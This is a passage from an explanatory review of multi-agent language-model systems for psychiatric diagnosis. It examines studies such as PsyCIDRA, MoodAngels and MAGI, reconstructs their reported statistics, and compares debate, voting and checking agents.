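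The graph's own advantage is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers generated most of the patients from the same DSM decision paths, which favors any system that follows them. The paper also compares WiseMind's accuracy with an 86.0% figure for clinicians, which comes from earlier literature. No clinician interviewed these patients. Four authors work for and own shares in a company that is developing the technology commercially.

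The paper's abstract reports the 85.6% accuracy "across 1206 simulated conversations and 180 real user sessions", but the figure comes only from the simulated conversations. The "real users" were six evaluators with backgrounds in computing and human-computer interaction, not patients. Each received a patient profile and retold it in their own words. In the 180 sessions, they found WiseMind more helpful and empathetic than the single-agent versions, but these sessions provide no evidence about its accuracy with patients.

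Bi and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit for conversation. Experts rated interviews with simulated participants on a five-point scale. MAGI scored 3.46 for guiding the conversation and 3.50 for completeness, compared with 3.31 and 3.37 for a single model that followed the MINI. MAGI scored 3.50 for accuracy of understanding, practically the same as the 3.51 for a single model that had the DSM-5 criteria. Experts therefore rated the four-agent interviews as slightly more thorough, but these ratings don't show whether the interviews led to better diagnoses.

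### Better instructions on finished transcripts

MAGI's more impressive results come from a different test, in which four language models diagnosed each person from a finished interview transcript. Bi and colleagues collected interviews with 1,002 people through university mental health services, and two licensed psychologists supplied the reference diagnoses. The models were given a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or the diagnosis agent's instructions, which explain how to decide whether each criterion is met.

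The paper concludes that MAGI improves on single-agent baselines by 32%. However, every condition in the diagnosis test is one model reading a transcript, so the test compares instructions. The study did not diagnose the same people after an interview by a single agent.

The instructions had large and uneven effects. These are the counts for GPT-4o, worked out from the reported recall, precision and accuracy.

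| Condition | People who had it | Found, plain request | Found, detailed criteria | False alarms, plain request | False alarms, detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 66 | 41 | 29 | 100 | 9 |
| Generalized anxiety | 179 | 139 | 135 | 3 | 1 |
| Social anxiety | 48 | 47 | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Suicide risk | 87 | 21 | 81 | 1 | 4 |

For suicide risk, using the detailed criteria correctly identified 60 more people and added three false alarms. For depression, it removed 91 false alarms but missed 12 more people with the disorder, so GPT-4o detected fewer than half of those who had it. Accuracy for depression still rose from 87.5% to 95.4% despite these missed cases, but a program that labeled all 1,002 people as not depressed would have been 93.4% accurate.

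The wording of the criteria probably explains both results. The model could count depressed mood as present only if it found a "yes" to two questions, one about any two-week period in the person's life and one about the past two weeks. A person who gave one clear answer and one hesitant answer would not meet this criterion. The suicide criteria are much looser, because a single report of suicidal thoughts, a plan or an attempt is enough. Part of the gain on suicide risk may come from telling the model what the psychologists counted as risk.

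A few worked examples sometimes helped as much as the detailed criteria. Adding examples to the plain request raised GPT-4o's F1 for social anxiety from 0.75 to 0.92, while the detailed criteria scored 0.80 without examples and 0.86 with them. For depression and suicide risk, the detailed criteria still gave higher scores.

None of this would help Mara, because the depression instructions don't check for past mania. They count symptoms and check for distress or impairment, so a model that followed them perfectly would diagnose her with depression. The study also did not test bipolar disorder.

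The test of DSM5AgentFlow was much larger but provides even less evidence about whether dividing the interview helps. It used 8,000 generated dialogues covering ten disorders, 2,000 from each of four fairly small models. Diagnostic accuracy ranged from 52% to 70%, but there was no single-model baseline, so nobody knows whether one model could have done the same. To reduce computation, the researchers also generated each conversation in a single pass. The therapist agent therefore never had to do the hard part of interviewing, which is adapting to answers it could not foresee.

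The test is more useful for showing the limits of a fixed questionnaire. For adjustment disorder, in which distress follows an identifiable stressful event, three of the four models had an F1 below 0.03 and usually misdiagnosed it as depression. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* suggests that the questionnaire lacks the detail about timing and circumstances that clinicians need to distinguish the two. If so, adding another agent would not help, because that detail was never in the conversation.

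Pleasant conversation was again a poor indicator of diagnostic accuracy. A language model graded the dialogues and gave those from Llama-4 and Mistral-Saba average scores between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5, but these two models had the lowest diagnostic accuracy, at 52% and 57%. GPT-4.1-Nano's dialogues scored between 1.9 and 2.5, yet its overall diagnostic F1 was 0.73, better than either model.

A well-organized explanation can also support a wrong diagnosis. The paper presents one Qwen-QWQ answer as ideal because it lists its reasons in numbered steps, quotes the client and cites DSM-5 criteria. But the answer gives a diagnosis of schizophreniform disorder after three weeks of hallucinations, and that diagnosis requires at least a month of symptoms.

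### Better interviewing or better diagnosing?

Mohammadi and colleagues designed a test that separates the effect of the interview from the effect of the diagnostic step. They compared PsyCIDRA's interviewer and diagnoser with plain versions that had the same tasks but no tools and much less guidance. They tested every combination on the same 53 simulated patients, which they had generated from psychiatric records. If the full interviewer improves the result with either diagnoser, the gain comes from better questions.

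The plain system also uses one agent to interview and another to diagnose. The experiment therefore measures what notes, reference material and guidance add to a system that already divides the work, but it can't show whether the division itself helps.

The table gives the share of patients for whom the system ranked the reference diagnosis first.

| Backbone model | Both plain | Full diagnoser only | Full interviewer only | Both full |
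|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

For Terra and both DeepSeek models, the full interviewer produced all or nearly all of the gain. With that interviewer in place, replacing the plain diagnoser with the full one made no difference to the first-ranked diagnosis. For Luna, the full diagnoser contributed more. It added 9.4 points alone and the full interviewer alone added only 1.9, but the two together added 15.1.

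One possible reason is that Luna ran with its built-in reasoning turned off. The full diagnoser has to set out the evidence and compare the alternatives before it names a disorder, which may have substituted for that reasoning. Luna also consulted the expert-written advice about seven times per interview, compared with once in every two or three interviews for Terra, though frequent use evidently doesn't guarantee better questions.

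With only 53 patients, each one accounts for 1.9 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The researchers repeated the Terra experiment with a limit of 24 exchanges instead of 16. When both interviewers were paired with the plain diagnoser, the full interviewer's advantage shrank from five patients to one. The complete system was right for 44 patients both times, while the plain system went from 39 to 40. Some of the full interviewer's apparent contribution may be luck, or longer conversations may have helped the plain interviewer make up part of the difference.

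The team had also used these 53 patients while developing the system. A fairer test used 81 new patients, with Terra as the underlying model. PsyCIDRA ranked the right diagnosis first for 60.5% of them, and the plain system did so for 51.9%. The difference is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 18.9, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none.

Both systems did worse than before, probably because the new patients had more varied disorders. More than half fell outside the anxiety, obsessive-compulsive and mood groups, compared with about a sixth of the earlier patients. PsyCIDRA's lead came almost entirely from choosing the exact diagnosis within the right family of disorders. It identified the right family for 61 patients, while the plain system did so for 60.

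PsyCIDRA labeled only five of its first-ranked diagnoses as high-confidence, and all five were right. The plain system gave 46 of its first-ranked diagnoses that label, and 15 were wrong. Five cases are too few to show that a clinician could rely on PsyCIDRA's label, but a system that is wrong in a third of its high-confidence diagnoses could do more harm than one that marks its diagnoses as uncertain.

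### Interviews with people

The same team then tested both systems on people. Adult volunteers in Iran signed up online, and an automatic procedure assigned each to PsyCIDRA or the plain system. The analysis covers 49 PsyCIDRA interviews and 52 plain ones. Two psychologists read each transcript without knowing which system had produced it and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. They settled disagreements by discussion.

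PsyCIDRA agreed with the psychologists about whether to offer any diagnosis in 39 of 49 cases (79.6%), and the plain system agreed in 34 of 52 (65.4%). These figures measure only a yes-or-no decision, so a system could agree with the psychologists that a diagnosis was justified but name a different disorder.

The difference is 14.2 percentage points. Because the two groups contain different people, its standard error is

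√(0.796 × 0.204 / 49 + 0.654 × 0.346 / 52) = 0.088

or 8.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points, and so a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +31. Mohammadi and colleagues use a slightly different method and get −3.3 to 30.5. PsyCIDRA is probably better on this measure, but a study of this size can't rule out that it is no better or slightly worse. Its interviews also used about 13 times as much text processing as the plain ones, so the systems did not compete with equal computing resources.

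Comparing the diagnosers alone gives a firmer result, because both read all 101 transcripts. The full diagnoser agreed with the psychologists about whether to offer a diagnosis in 81 cases and the plain one in 70, a difference of 10.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 18.0). Among the 43 people for whom the psychologists named a disorder, the full diagnoser ranked that disorder first for 29 and the plain diagnoser for 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

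The full diagnoser's main advantage was that it more often withheld a diagnosis when the psychologists did. Of the 58 people to whom the psychologists gave no diagnosis, the full diagnoser also gave none to 39, compared with 27 for the plain diagnoser. The full diagnoser named a disorder for the other 19, most often adjustment disorder. Among the 65 volunteers who said that no professional had ever given them a diagnosis, the psychologists named a disorder for 21, the full diagnoser for 34 and the plain diagnoser for 45.

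Every simulated patient had a disorder, so the tests with simulated patients could not measure how well a system recognizes that a person has none. That may be why Terra's full diagnoser seemed to add so little in simulation but proved useful with volunteers, many of whom had no clear disorder.

The psychologists in the human study never spoke to the volunteers and judged only what the system had found out. This matters for Mara because if the system failed to ask about mania, the psychologists would not know about it either, and both could wrongly agree on depression. None of the 43 people had bipolar disorder as the psychologists' main diagnosis, so the study gives no direct evidence on how well the system detects it.

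### Warmer interviews, missed questions

The psychologists also rated each system's interviews with the volunteers from 1 to 5. PsyCIDRA scored higher for rapport (4.03 versus 3.81) and conversational flow (4.01 versus 3.70), but lower for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 versus 3.68). Diagnostic inquiry covers whether the interviewer asked about the main symptoms, their timing, their effect on daily life and other possible explanations.

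The lower score comes mainly from one psychologist, who rated PsyCIDRA's inquiry 0.41 points below the plain system's. The other rated it 0.09 points above. They disagreed most about questions on medical causes and substance use, where one psychologist scored the two systems nearly equally and the other gave PsyCIDRA 2.27 and the plain system 3.35. With only two raters, it is hard to say who was right. But an interviewer that asks too little about medication could easily miss Mara's steroids, even if she felt comfortable talking to it.

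The safety results are also a reason for caution. At least one psychologist flagged poor handling of a crisis in two of the 49 PsyCIDRA interviews, and both psychologists flagged one of these. Neither flagged this problem in any of the 52 plain interviews. In the earlier tests with simulated patients, experts flagged the same problem in one of 23 PsyCIDRA interviews and none of the 23 plain ones.

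These numbers are too small to show that PsyCIDRA is more dangerous. They do show that a safety tool is not enough, since the interviewer has to recognize the danger and use the tool. The flags also don't cover everyone who took part, because the analysis left out four interviews that were stopped early for safety reasons, three at the participant's request and one by the model.

WiseMind instead uses a separate step to screen each patient message for signs of danger before the diagnosing agent reads it. Wu and colleagues tested this step on five simulated conversations that involved suicidal or homicidal talk, and it raised an alert in all five. A system that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching all five. The researchers turned risk detection off when they measured diagnostic accuracy, so the 85.6% figure comes from a version of WiseMind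 that should never be used with patients.

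## Does debate produce better diagnoses than independent judgment or a vote?

When agents that have read the same case disagree on the diagnosis, the system can count votes, let a judge agent choose, or have the agents debate first. Debate is attractive because it gives a single correct agent a chance to persuade the others.

Tests on psychiatric data have so far provided little evidence that debate improves diagnosis. On 561 hospital cases, adding a debate raised the number of correct answers from 518 to 519 with one backbone model and lowered it from 520 to 518 with another. On a smaller set of audio diaries, debate did worse than a majority vote and, on most measures, worse than the best single model.

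### Three diagnosers, two debaters and a judge

*MoodAngels*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes a system that assesses only whether a person has a mood disorder, meaning depression or bipolar disorder. The researchers set aside 561 of their 2,804 anonymized hospital cases for testing and let the agents look up the other 2,243.

The cases included results from 13 rating scales, eight that patients fill in and five that clinicians administer. The researchers measured how strongly each question and each total score correlated with having a mood disorder in the 2,243 past cases. They kept the top 5% and added two PHQ-9 questions, for a total of 16 items about depressed mood, suicidal thoughts, energy and interest, anxiety, and sleep.

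None of the 16 items covers mania, although three of the 13 scales do. Total scores on a standard mania scale correlated with mood disorder at 0.32, compared with 0.63 for the Hamilton depression scale, probably because most patients with mood disorders were depressed. A patient who was manic but not depressed could score low on all 16 items, and the system would then have to rely on the medical record.

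Three diagnosers, all running on the same backbone model, get the 16 items and the medical record if there is one. Each also gets the five DSM-5 passages that best match the record. The first diagnoser gets no past cases. The second gets the five most similar past records and the five most similar sets of scale answers, with their diagnoses. The third gets a written comparison of those cases with the current one.

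The two debaters and the judge take part only if the other three disagree. The debaters are instructed to stick to their stance, so in every debate one agent defends a wrong answer as well as it can.

### What each part added

The results with GPT-4o show how much each step contributed. *MoodAngels* reports the accuracies, and the counts follow from them.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct, of 561 |
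|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, total scores | 79.7% | 447 |
| One agent with DSM-5 retrieval, total scores | 85.2% | 478 |
| The same agent with the 16 selected items | 92.0% | 516 |
| One agent that also sees past cases | 92.3% | 518 |
| Three agents with debate | 92.5% | 519 |

Selecting the items added 38 correct answers, more than any other step, and using total scores instead would lower the agent's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Part of this benefit may come from leaving out unrelated scales, such as one on childhood trauma, because four of the 16 "items" are total scores for depression or anxiety. Debate added one correct answer. With DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone, the debate system scored 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for the agent that saw no past cases.

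According to the abstract, the full system improves further on the single agent, but the difference is one case in 561, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Debate also had limited room to help, because at most 136 cases can have gone to debate. The three GPT-4o diagnosers made 136 errors between them, and every disagreement on a yes-or-no question involves at least one error.

### Which patients the system missed

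The published results in the *MoodAngels* preprint are inconsistent, and the most likely correction implies that the debate system finds fewer of the people who have a mood disorder than GPT-4o alone does. The column headed "sensitivity" shows the opposite, with scores of 0.631 for GPT-4o alone and 0.881 for the debate system.

The first problem is that the preprint has probably swapped two patient counts. It lists 56 test cases with a mood disorder, 190 with another disorder and 315 with none. GPT-4o's reported sensitivity of 0.631 isn't possible with 56 mood disorder cases, because finding 35 of them would give 0.625 and finding 36 would give 0.643. The past cases include 759 people with a mood disorder and 225 with another disorder. The test set is a quarter of that size, so similar proportions would give about 190 people with a mood disorder and 56 with another disorder.

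The second problem is the column itself. The table also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarizes all four counts in one number. It is 1 for perfect diagnoses and about 0 for guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed cases. GPT-4o made 114 errors. If it found 63.1% of 190 people, or 120, it would have missed 70 and raised 44 false alarms. That would give an MCC of 0.53, but the table gives 0.639.

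Now suppose that 0.631 is precision instead. With 114 errors, GPT-4o must then have found 183 people, missed 7 and raised 107 false alarms:

- Precision = 183 / (183 + 107) = 0.631
- Accuracy = (183 + 264) / 561 = 0.797
- MCC = (183 × 264 − 107 × 7) / √(290 × 190 × 371 × 271) = 0.639

All three match the table, and so does the average F1 of 0.792. The same reading reproduces every score to three decimals for nine of the twelve systems, including all eight that use agents. It only roughly fits the other three, which are DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mistral run alone. The counts below are a reconstruction because the researchers did not report them.

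| Version | Missed, of 190 | False alarms, of 371 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 7 | 107 |
| GPT-4o agent, no past cases | 11 | 34 |
| GPT-4o agent, past cases shown | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-4o agent, past cases compared | 17 | 31 |
| GPT-4o agents with debate | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 agent, no past cases | 13 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 agents with debate | 16 | 27 |

On this reading, sensitivity fell from 96.3% for GPT-4o alone to 90.0% for the debate system, while specificity rose from 71.2% to 93.8%. The debate system is much more accurate overall, but it misses more people with a mood disorder.

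Debate missed more cases than any of its three diagnosers. Compared with the best one, it removed ten false alarms but added nine missed cases. That trade could suit a tool that confirms a suspected diagnosis but not one that screens people. The speaking order may have caused the extra misses, since the agent that argues against a mood disorder always speaks last in a round. Swapping the order would be an easy way to test this.

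The preprint does not compare debate with a majority vote of the same three diagnosers. In the reconstruction, the GPT-4o diagnosers missed 11, 10 and 17 people, for a total of 38 misses. A majority vote misses someone only if at least two diagnosers do, so it could have missed at most 19 people, which is how many debate missed. However, a vote might have raised more false alarms, and the DeepSeek-V3 figures don't show whether it would have missed more or fewer people than debate did.

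### A clue that has nothing to do with symptoms

Everyone in this dataset had a medical record except the people without a mental disorder. The researchers did not tell the agents this, but an agent could see whether a record existed. If the reconstruction is right, a rule that ignores symptoms and diagnoses a mood disorder in everyone with a record would be correct for 190 + 315 = 505 people, or 90.0%.

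The debate system raised 23 false alarms, while this rule would have raised 56, so the agents did more than follow it. GPT-4o alone had the same records and made far more errors than the rule would have, so it evidently did not use the clue. The past cases may have made the clue easier to use, because every medical record among them belonged to someone with a disorder, and about three-quarters of those people had a mood disorder. Testing the system only on people with records would remove the clue.

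Another result in *MoodAngels* suggests that most of the useful information is in the scales. The researchers trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on artificial cases that contained only scale scores. It was right for 92.5% of real cases, the same as the debate system. The comparison is rough because the test cases were probably different, as the exact percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 561.

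The researchers also tested the agents on 140 of the artificial cases, which had no medical records. DeepSeek-V3 alone and the debate system built on it were each right in 82.1% of them. The three diagnosers scored between 80.0% and 82.1%. The agents' large advantage over a single model on hospital cases disappeared here, though artificial cases may lack details that the agents could have used.

### Why three votes can be better than one

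A majority vote improves accuracy when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 70%. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote's accuracy falls to 35.2%. Lenz and colleagues saw the benefit of pooling judgments among clinicians, whose most common rating was more accurate than the average individual's.

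Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a more general result for N independent agents that choose among K answers. Let Δ be the probability that an agent gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the chance that the vote is right is at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

The chance that the vote is correct approaches certainty as N grows, even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most common one. But with four possible diagnoses and a Δ of 0.2, this version of the theorem applies only above 100 agents, so it doesn't cover a panel of three.

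Adding votes also makes an error that the agents share more certain to win. If nobody asked Mara about past mania, every agent that reads her transcript will most likely answer major depression, and using a hundred agents would only increase the majority for that wrong diagnosis.

Shared errors may explain why debate did not do better in *MoodAngels*. The three GPT-4o diagnosers were right for 92.0%, 92.3% and 91.4% of people. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right for about 98%, or 550 people, but the debate system was right for only 519. Either the diagnosers often made the same mistakes, which is likely because they used the same model and patient data, or the judge often chose the wrong side.

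### Vote, judge and debate on audio diaries

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared all three ways of settling disagreements. The data came from a study in which 231 people across the United States recorded audio diaries on their phones for 30 days. All had at least moderate persecutory ideation (thoughts that others intend to harm them). The test used 122 transcripts, each from a different person.

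The models labeled symptoms but did not diagnose anyone. For each transcript, they marked any of 16 types of delusional belief, along with the emotions and behavior connected to it. Two clinical psychologists provided the reference labels, and a third person settled their disagreements.

Three models, GLM-4.6, GPT-OSS and Qwen-3, first labeled every transcript independently. The vote took the majority answer. In the judge version, Qwen-3 read the reasoning of GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS and chose between their answers or combined them. In the debate version, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS discussed their disagreement for up to two turns, in which each could defend its answer, concede or propose a combination. Qwen-3 then made the final decision.

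These are the F1 scores with the most detailed instructions. The best single model differs from column to column.

| Method | Type of delusion | Any delusion | Emotion | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.777 | 0.873 | 0.768 | 0.615 |
| Majority vote | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| Judge | 0.775 | 0.866 | 0.738 | 0.584 |
| Debate | 0.765 | 0.835 | 0.719 | 0.634 |

The vote hardly improved on the best single model for delusions, but it helped more with emotions and behavior. This is expected, because a vote can differ from a single model's answer only where the models disagree. The three models agreed most closely on the type of delusion (kappa of 0.73 to 0.78) and less on emotion (0.65 to 0.69) and behavior (0.24 to 0.42).

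Better instructions improved classification of delusion type more than any way of combining the models' answers. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised the three models' individual scores by 0.07 to 0.11. When the models had only the category names, the vote beat the best single model by about 0.04, but with the full instructions its lead shrank to 0.002. But the detailed instructions lowered all three models' scores on emotions.

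Debate lowered performance mainly on the hardest transcripts, the 31 of 122 on which GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS gave different types of delusion. On the other 91, their shared answer had an F1 of 0.857. On the 31 disputed transcripts, GLM-4.6 alone scored 0.615, GPT-OSS 0.603, Qwen-3 0.612 and the judge 0.618, while debate scored 0.545. On the simpler question of whether there was any delusion, the single models scored between 0.769 and 0.833 on the disputed transcripts, and debate scored 0.667.

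The reported scores imply that on the 31 disputed transcripts, GLM-4.6 gave 16 correct labels for the type of delusion, GPT-OSS gave 19, and debate gave 12. These are small numbers. Chen and colleagues give no separate score for the vote on these transcripts, but it can be estimated from the vote's overall score. When GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS agree, their answer is already the majority, so the vote and the debate can differ only on the disputed transcripts. The vote's estimated F1 there is about 0.6, which is roughly what each model achieved alone and better than debate.

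The reference labels for such transcripts are also uncertain. Before the third person stepped in, the two psychologists agreed in only 61.8% of cases on whether a transcript contained a delusion.

### How a correct answer gets lost

Chen and colleagues describe one debate in detail. A speaker suspected that people were researching them online for material to use against them, but spoke tentatively and called such thoughts irrational. The psychologists and GPT-OSS both labeled this a persecutory delusion. GLM-4.6 labeled it as no delusion because it defined a delusion as a fixed conviction, and the speaker expressed doubt.

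GPT-OSS dropped its answer in its first turn and formally conceded in its second. Qwen-3 then confirmed that there was no delusion. The result of a majority vote would have depended on Qwen-3's original answer, which the paper does not report, so a vote might have failed here too.

GLM-4.6's argument was reasonable. Psychiatrists define delusions by how firmly a person holds them, while the psychologists' label seems to reflect the content of the belief. A better instruction about expressed doubt might have prevented the error. But the discussion produced no new evidence about the speaker, and it removed the only sign that the case was uncertain. A clinician who saw only the final ruling would not know that the labels had conflicted, and so would have no reason to read the transcript.

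Models abandon correct answers in other subjects too. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three small models answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then debate for two rounds and vote. Models that changed their answers switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. On the common-sense questions, every combination of models did worse after debating than with a vote on their first answers.

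An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and this is the agent that debate is supposed to help. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the harmful switches and in many cases increased them. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study, is now old, and newer models may abandon correct answers less often. However, one of the models that Chen and colleagues used still conceded, though their models are newer and much larger.

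*MoodAngels* prevents concessions by telling each debater to stick to its side. This protects a correct minority, but the judge can't use the debaters' confidence to tell who is right, because the agent on the wrong side has to sound just as sure. Neither team tested the other's rule, so it isn't clear which rule causes more errors.

### Why talking may change little on average

Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why debate may add so little. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

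Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.7. It then reads five answers, each of which is also right with probability 0.7. On average, 3.5 of them are right and 1.5 are wrong, so the new probability is

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

A debate may move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but these shifts cancel out on average, which makes the process a martingale. A vote among the agents can still be more accurate than a single agent, but debating before the vote does not improve its accuracy on average.

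The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. Debate should help if correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, but it does harm if a fluent wrong argument is more persuasive, as it was when GPT-OSS conceded. The theorem doesn't settle whether language models find correct arguments more convincing, so that has to be tested empirically.

Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that debating makes individual small models only slightly more accurate, if at all. They ran five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Each agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat from one round of debate to the next, as the theory predicts.

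### The best evidence for debate

Debate did beat a vote in some of these experiments. When Wynn and colleagues grouped one copy of each of their three models, debate raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4% on general-knowledge questions and from 86.8% to 90.2% on mathematics. Debate gives a strong model a chance to persuade weaker ones, whereas a vote counts all their answers equally. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2% on the same subjects, so leaving out the weaker models would have been better.

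Giving agents different roles may also help. Choi and colleagues found that debate between agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored up to 84.2% on a set of professional medicine questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

Debate has some favorable results in psychiatry. In the diary study, it scored 0.634 for behavior, higher than the judge and all three single models but slightly below the vote. In the reconstructed GPT-4o results, false alarms fell from 33 to 23, but additional missed cases almost offset that improvement.

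*MoodAngels* also describes a case that shows what debate is meant to do. A patient's questionnaires pointed to low mood, suicidal thoughts and loss of interest, but the clinician's ratings showed none of these. The medical record supported the questionnaires and also mentioned delusions and talking to oneself. None of the five closest DSM-5 passages concerned schizophrenia, the actual diagnosis. Using past cases and the debate, the judge correctly ruled out a mood disorder and concluded that the patient had hidden symptoms from the clinician. However, the researchers chose this example, and past cases may have contributed as much as the debate.

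The researchers also looked at cases in which the diagnosers disagreed or the debate reached the wrong answer. These usually involved borderline symptoms or a conflict between the medical record and the scales. A record might describe severe depression while the scales show almost no symptoms because the patient has recovered or is taking medication. Debating the same file cannot establish which is true, and the researchers acknowledge that such conflicts often require more information. They changed the system to flag these cases for a clinician.

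Debate could still be improved. Choi and colleagues tested a version in which an agent that had given a correct answer could never change it. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% for a vote. No real system could use this rule, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. They also tried two practical rules, in which agents either kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority or adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Each raised the average for two-round debates from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below a vote without debate.

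## Can a checking agent catch diagnostic errors?

Debate begins only when agents disagree, so it can't help with a mistake they all make. A checking agent can review every case and either correct the reasoning or send it back.

The measured benefits are small so far. In one system that scores depression, the checker lowered the average error by 0.22 points on a 24-point scale. In another, it improved the screening result for about two people in 56. A study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that models can remove many false diagnoses by checking their own lists, but the most accurate model tested removed nine correct diagnoses along with eight false ones.

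### What a checker can see

The simplest check is whether a symptom appears in the transcript. If a draft diagnosis lists poor appetite among Mara's symptoms, the checker can search the transcript and find no remark about food or weight. Checking the diagnostic criteria takes more work, because the checker has to count the symptoms, compare their duration with the required two weeks and check each exclusion.

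The checker in *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) looks for scores without evidence, missing information about how often a symptom occurred or how long it lasted, conflicting or repeated evidence, confusion between physical and emotional symptoms, and mismatches between a person's words and voice. It can send a doubtful score back once to the agent that produced it.

None of these checks can supply the answer to a question nobody asked, such as whether Mara has ever been manic. A checker that reviews only the reasons given for major depression will find them all sound, so it will notice the gap only if it works through the exclusions itself.

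A checker can also report missing evidence too often. Lenz and colleagues compared language models with clinicians and found that, even for symptoms that can be assessed from a transcript, the models marked 19.4% of ratings as impossible to assess, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians. A checker that did the same would send many adequate interviews back for more questions.

### Four agents and 37 interviews

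*A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (Ye, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested a checking agent on DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews conducted by an animated character that a person controls from another room. Each participant had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and the system has to predict their total score from what they said in the interview.

A perception agent lists the symptoms, a knowledge agent retrieves diagnostic criteria, a reasoning agent predicts the score, and an audit agent checks the reasoning against the criteria and the participant's words. All four run on the same backbone model. The researchers kept 37 of the 184 usable interviews for the final test. These are the average errors with Qwen2.5, the backbone on which the full system did best.

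| Version | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| One model, direct request | 5.35 |
| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 5.18 |
| All four agents | 5.02 |
| Without the perception agent | 5.31 |
| Without the knowledge agent | 5.19 |
| Without the audit agent | 5.24 |
| Without the knowledge and audit agents | 5.33 |

The full system also had the lowest error with LLaMA-3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. But a single model reasoning step by step reduced the error from 5.35 to 5.18, about half of the full system's improvement to 5.02. Without the auditor, the other three agents had a slightly higher error than that single model. The auditor therefore seems to matter, though removing the perception agent increased the error more.

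It isn't clear which interviews the ablations used. According to the paper, they used a separate set of 19, but the full system's reported error on that set is exactly the same as on the 37 test interviews.

The differences are also small for so few people. An average gain of 0.33 points over 37 interviews adds up to about 12 points. Ye and colleagues ran each version three times and report the full system's error as 5.02 ± 0.08, where 0.08 is the standard deviation between runs. Repeated runs show how much the model's answers change when it reads the same interviews again, but not how well it would do with 37 different people.

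The paper's 95% confidence interval, 4.91 to 5.14, is too narrow to include that uncertainty. Suppose the errors for individual people have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is plausible when the average error is 5. The interval would then be

5.02 ± 1.96 × 4 / √37 = 5.02 ± 1.29

or roughly 3.7 to 6.3. The difference between two versions is more certain than either score, because both versions read the same interviews. How much more certain depends on how the gain varied from person to person, which the paper doesn't report.

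The significance test doesn't resolve this. For Qwen2.5, the paper reports a p-value of 0.004 and an effect size of 1.13. If 1.13 is the usual effect size for paired data, the reported p-value fits neither three runs, which would give about 0.19, nor 37 people, which would give a value far below 0.001.

### What a constant guess would score

A program could ignore the interview and predict the same score for everyone. *Topic Modeling Based Multi-modal Depression Detection* (2018), an earlier study of these interviews, used the average score this way as a baseline, which it says "any workable regression algorithm should outperform". Ye and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

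A failed training run gives a rough idea of the error from giving everyone the same score. In *EmoTrack*, Wu, Li and He (2026) retrained an older depression model, and one attempt gave everyone nearly the same score. Its average error was about 5.4 points on the 47 interviews in the official DAIC-WOZ test set, and a well-chosen constant might do better. The errors of 5.35 for one model and 5.02 for four agents come from a different test set, but both are close to what a program might achieve without reading the interviews.

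One method in the *EmoTrack* comparison had a much lower average error, 2.82 points. A language model rates 23 features of an interview, and a formula fitted to labeled examples converts the ratings into a PHQ-8 score. The language model was newer than those Ye and colleagues used, but the formula also corrects for a model that consistently scores too high or too low.

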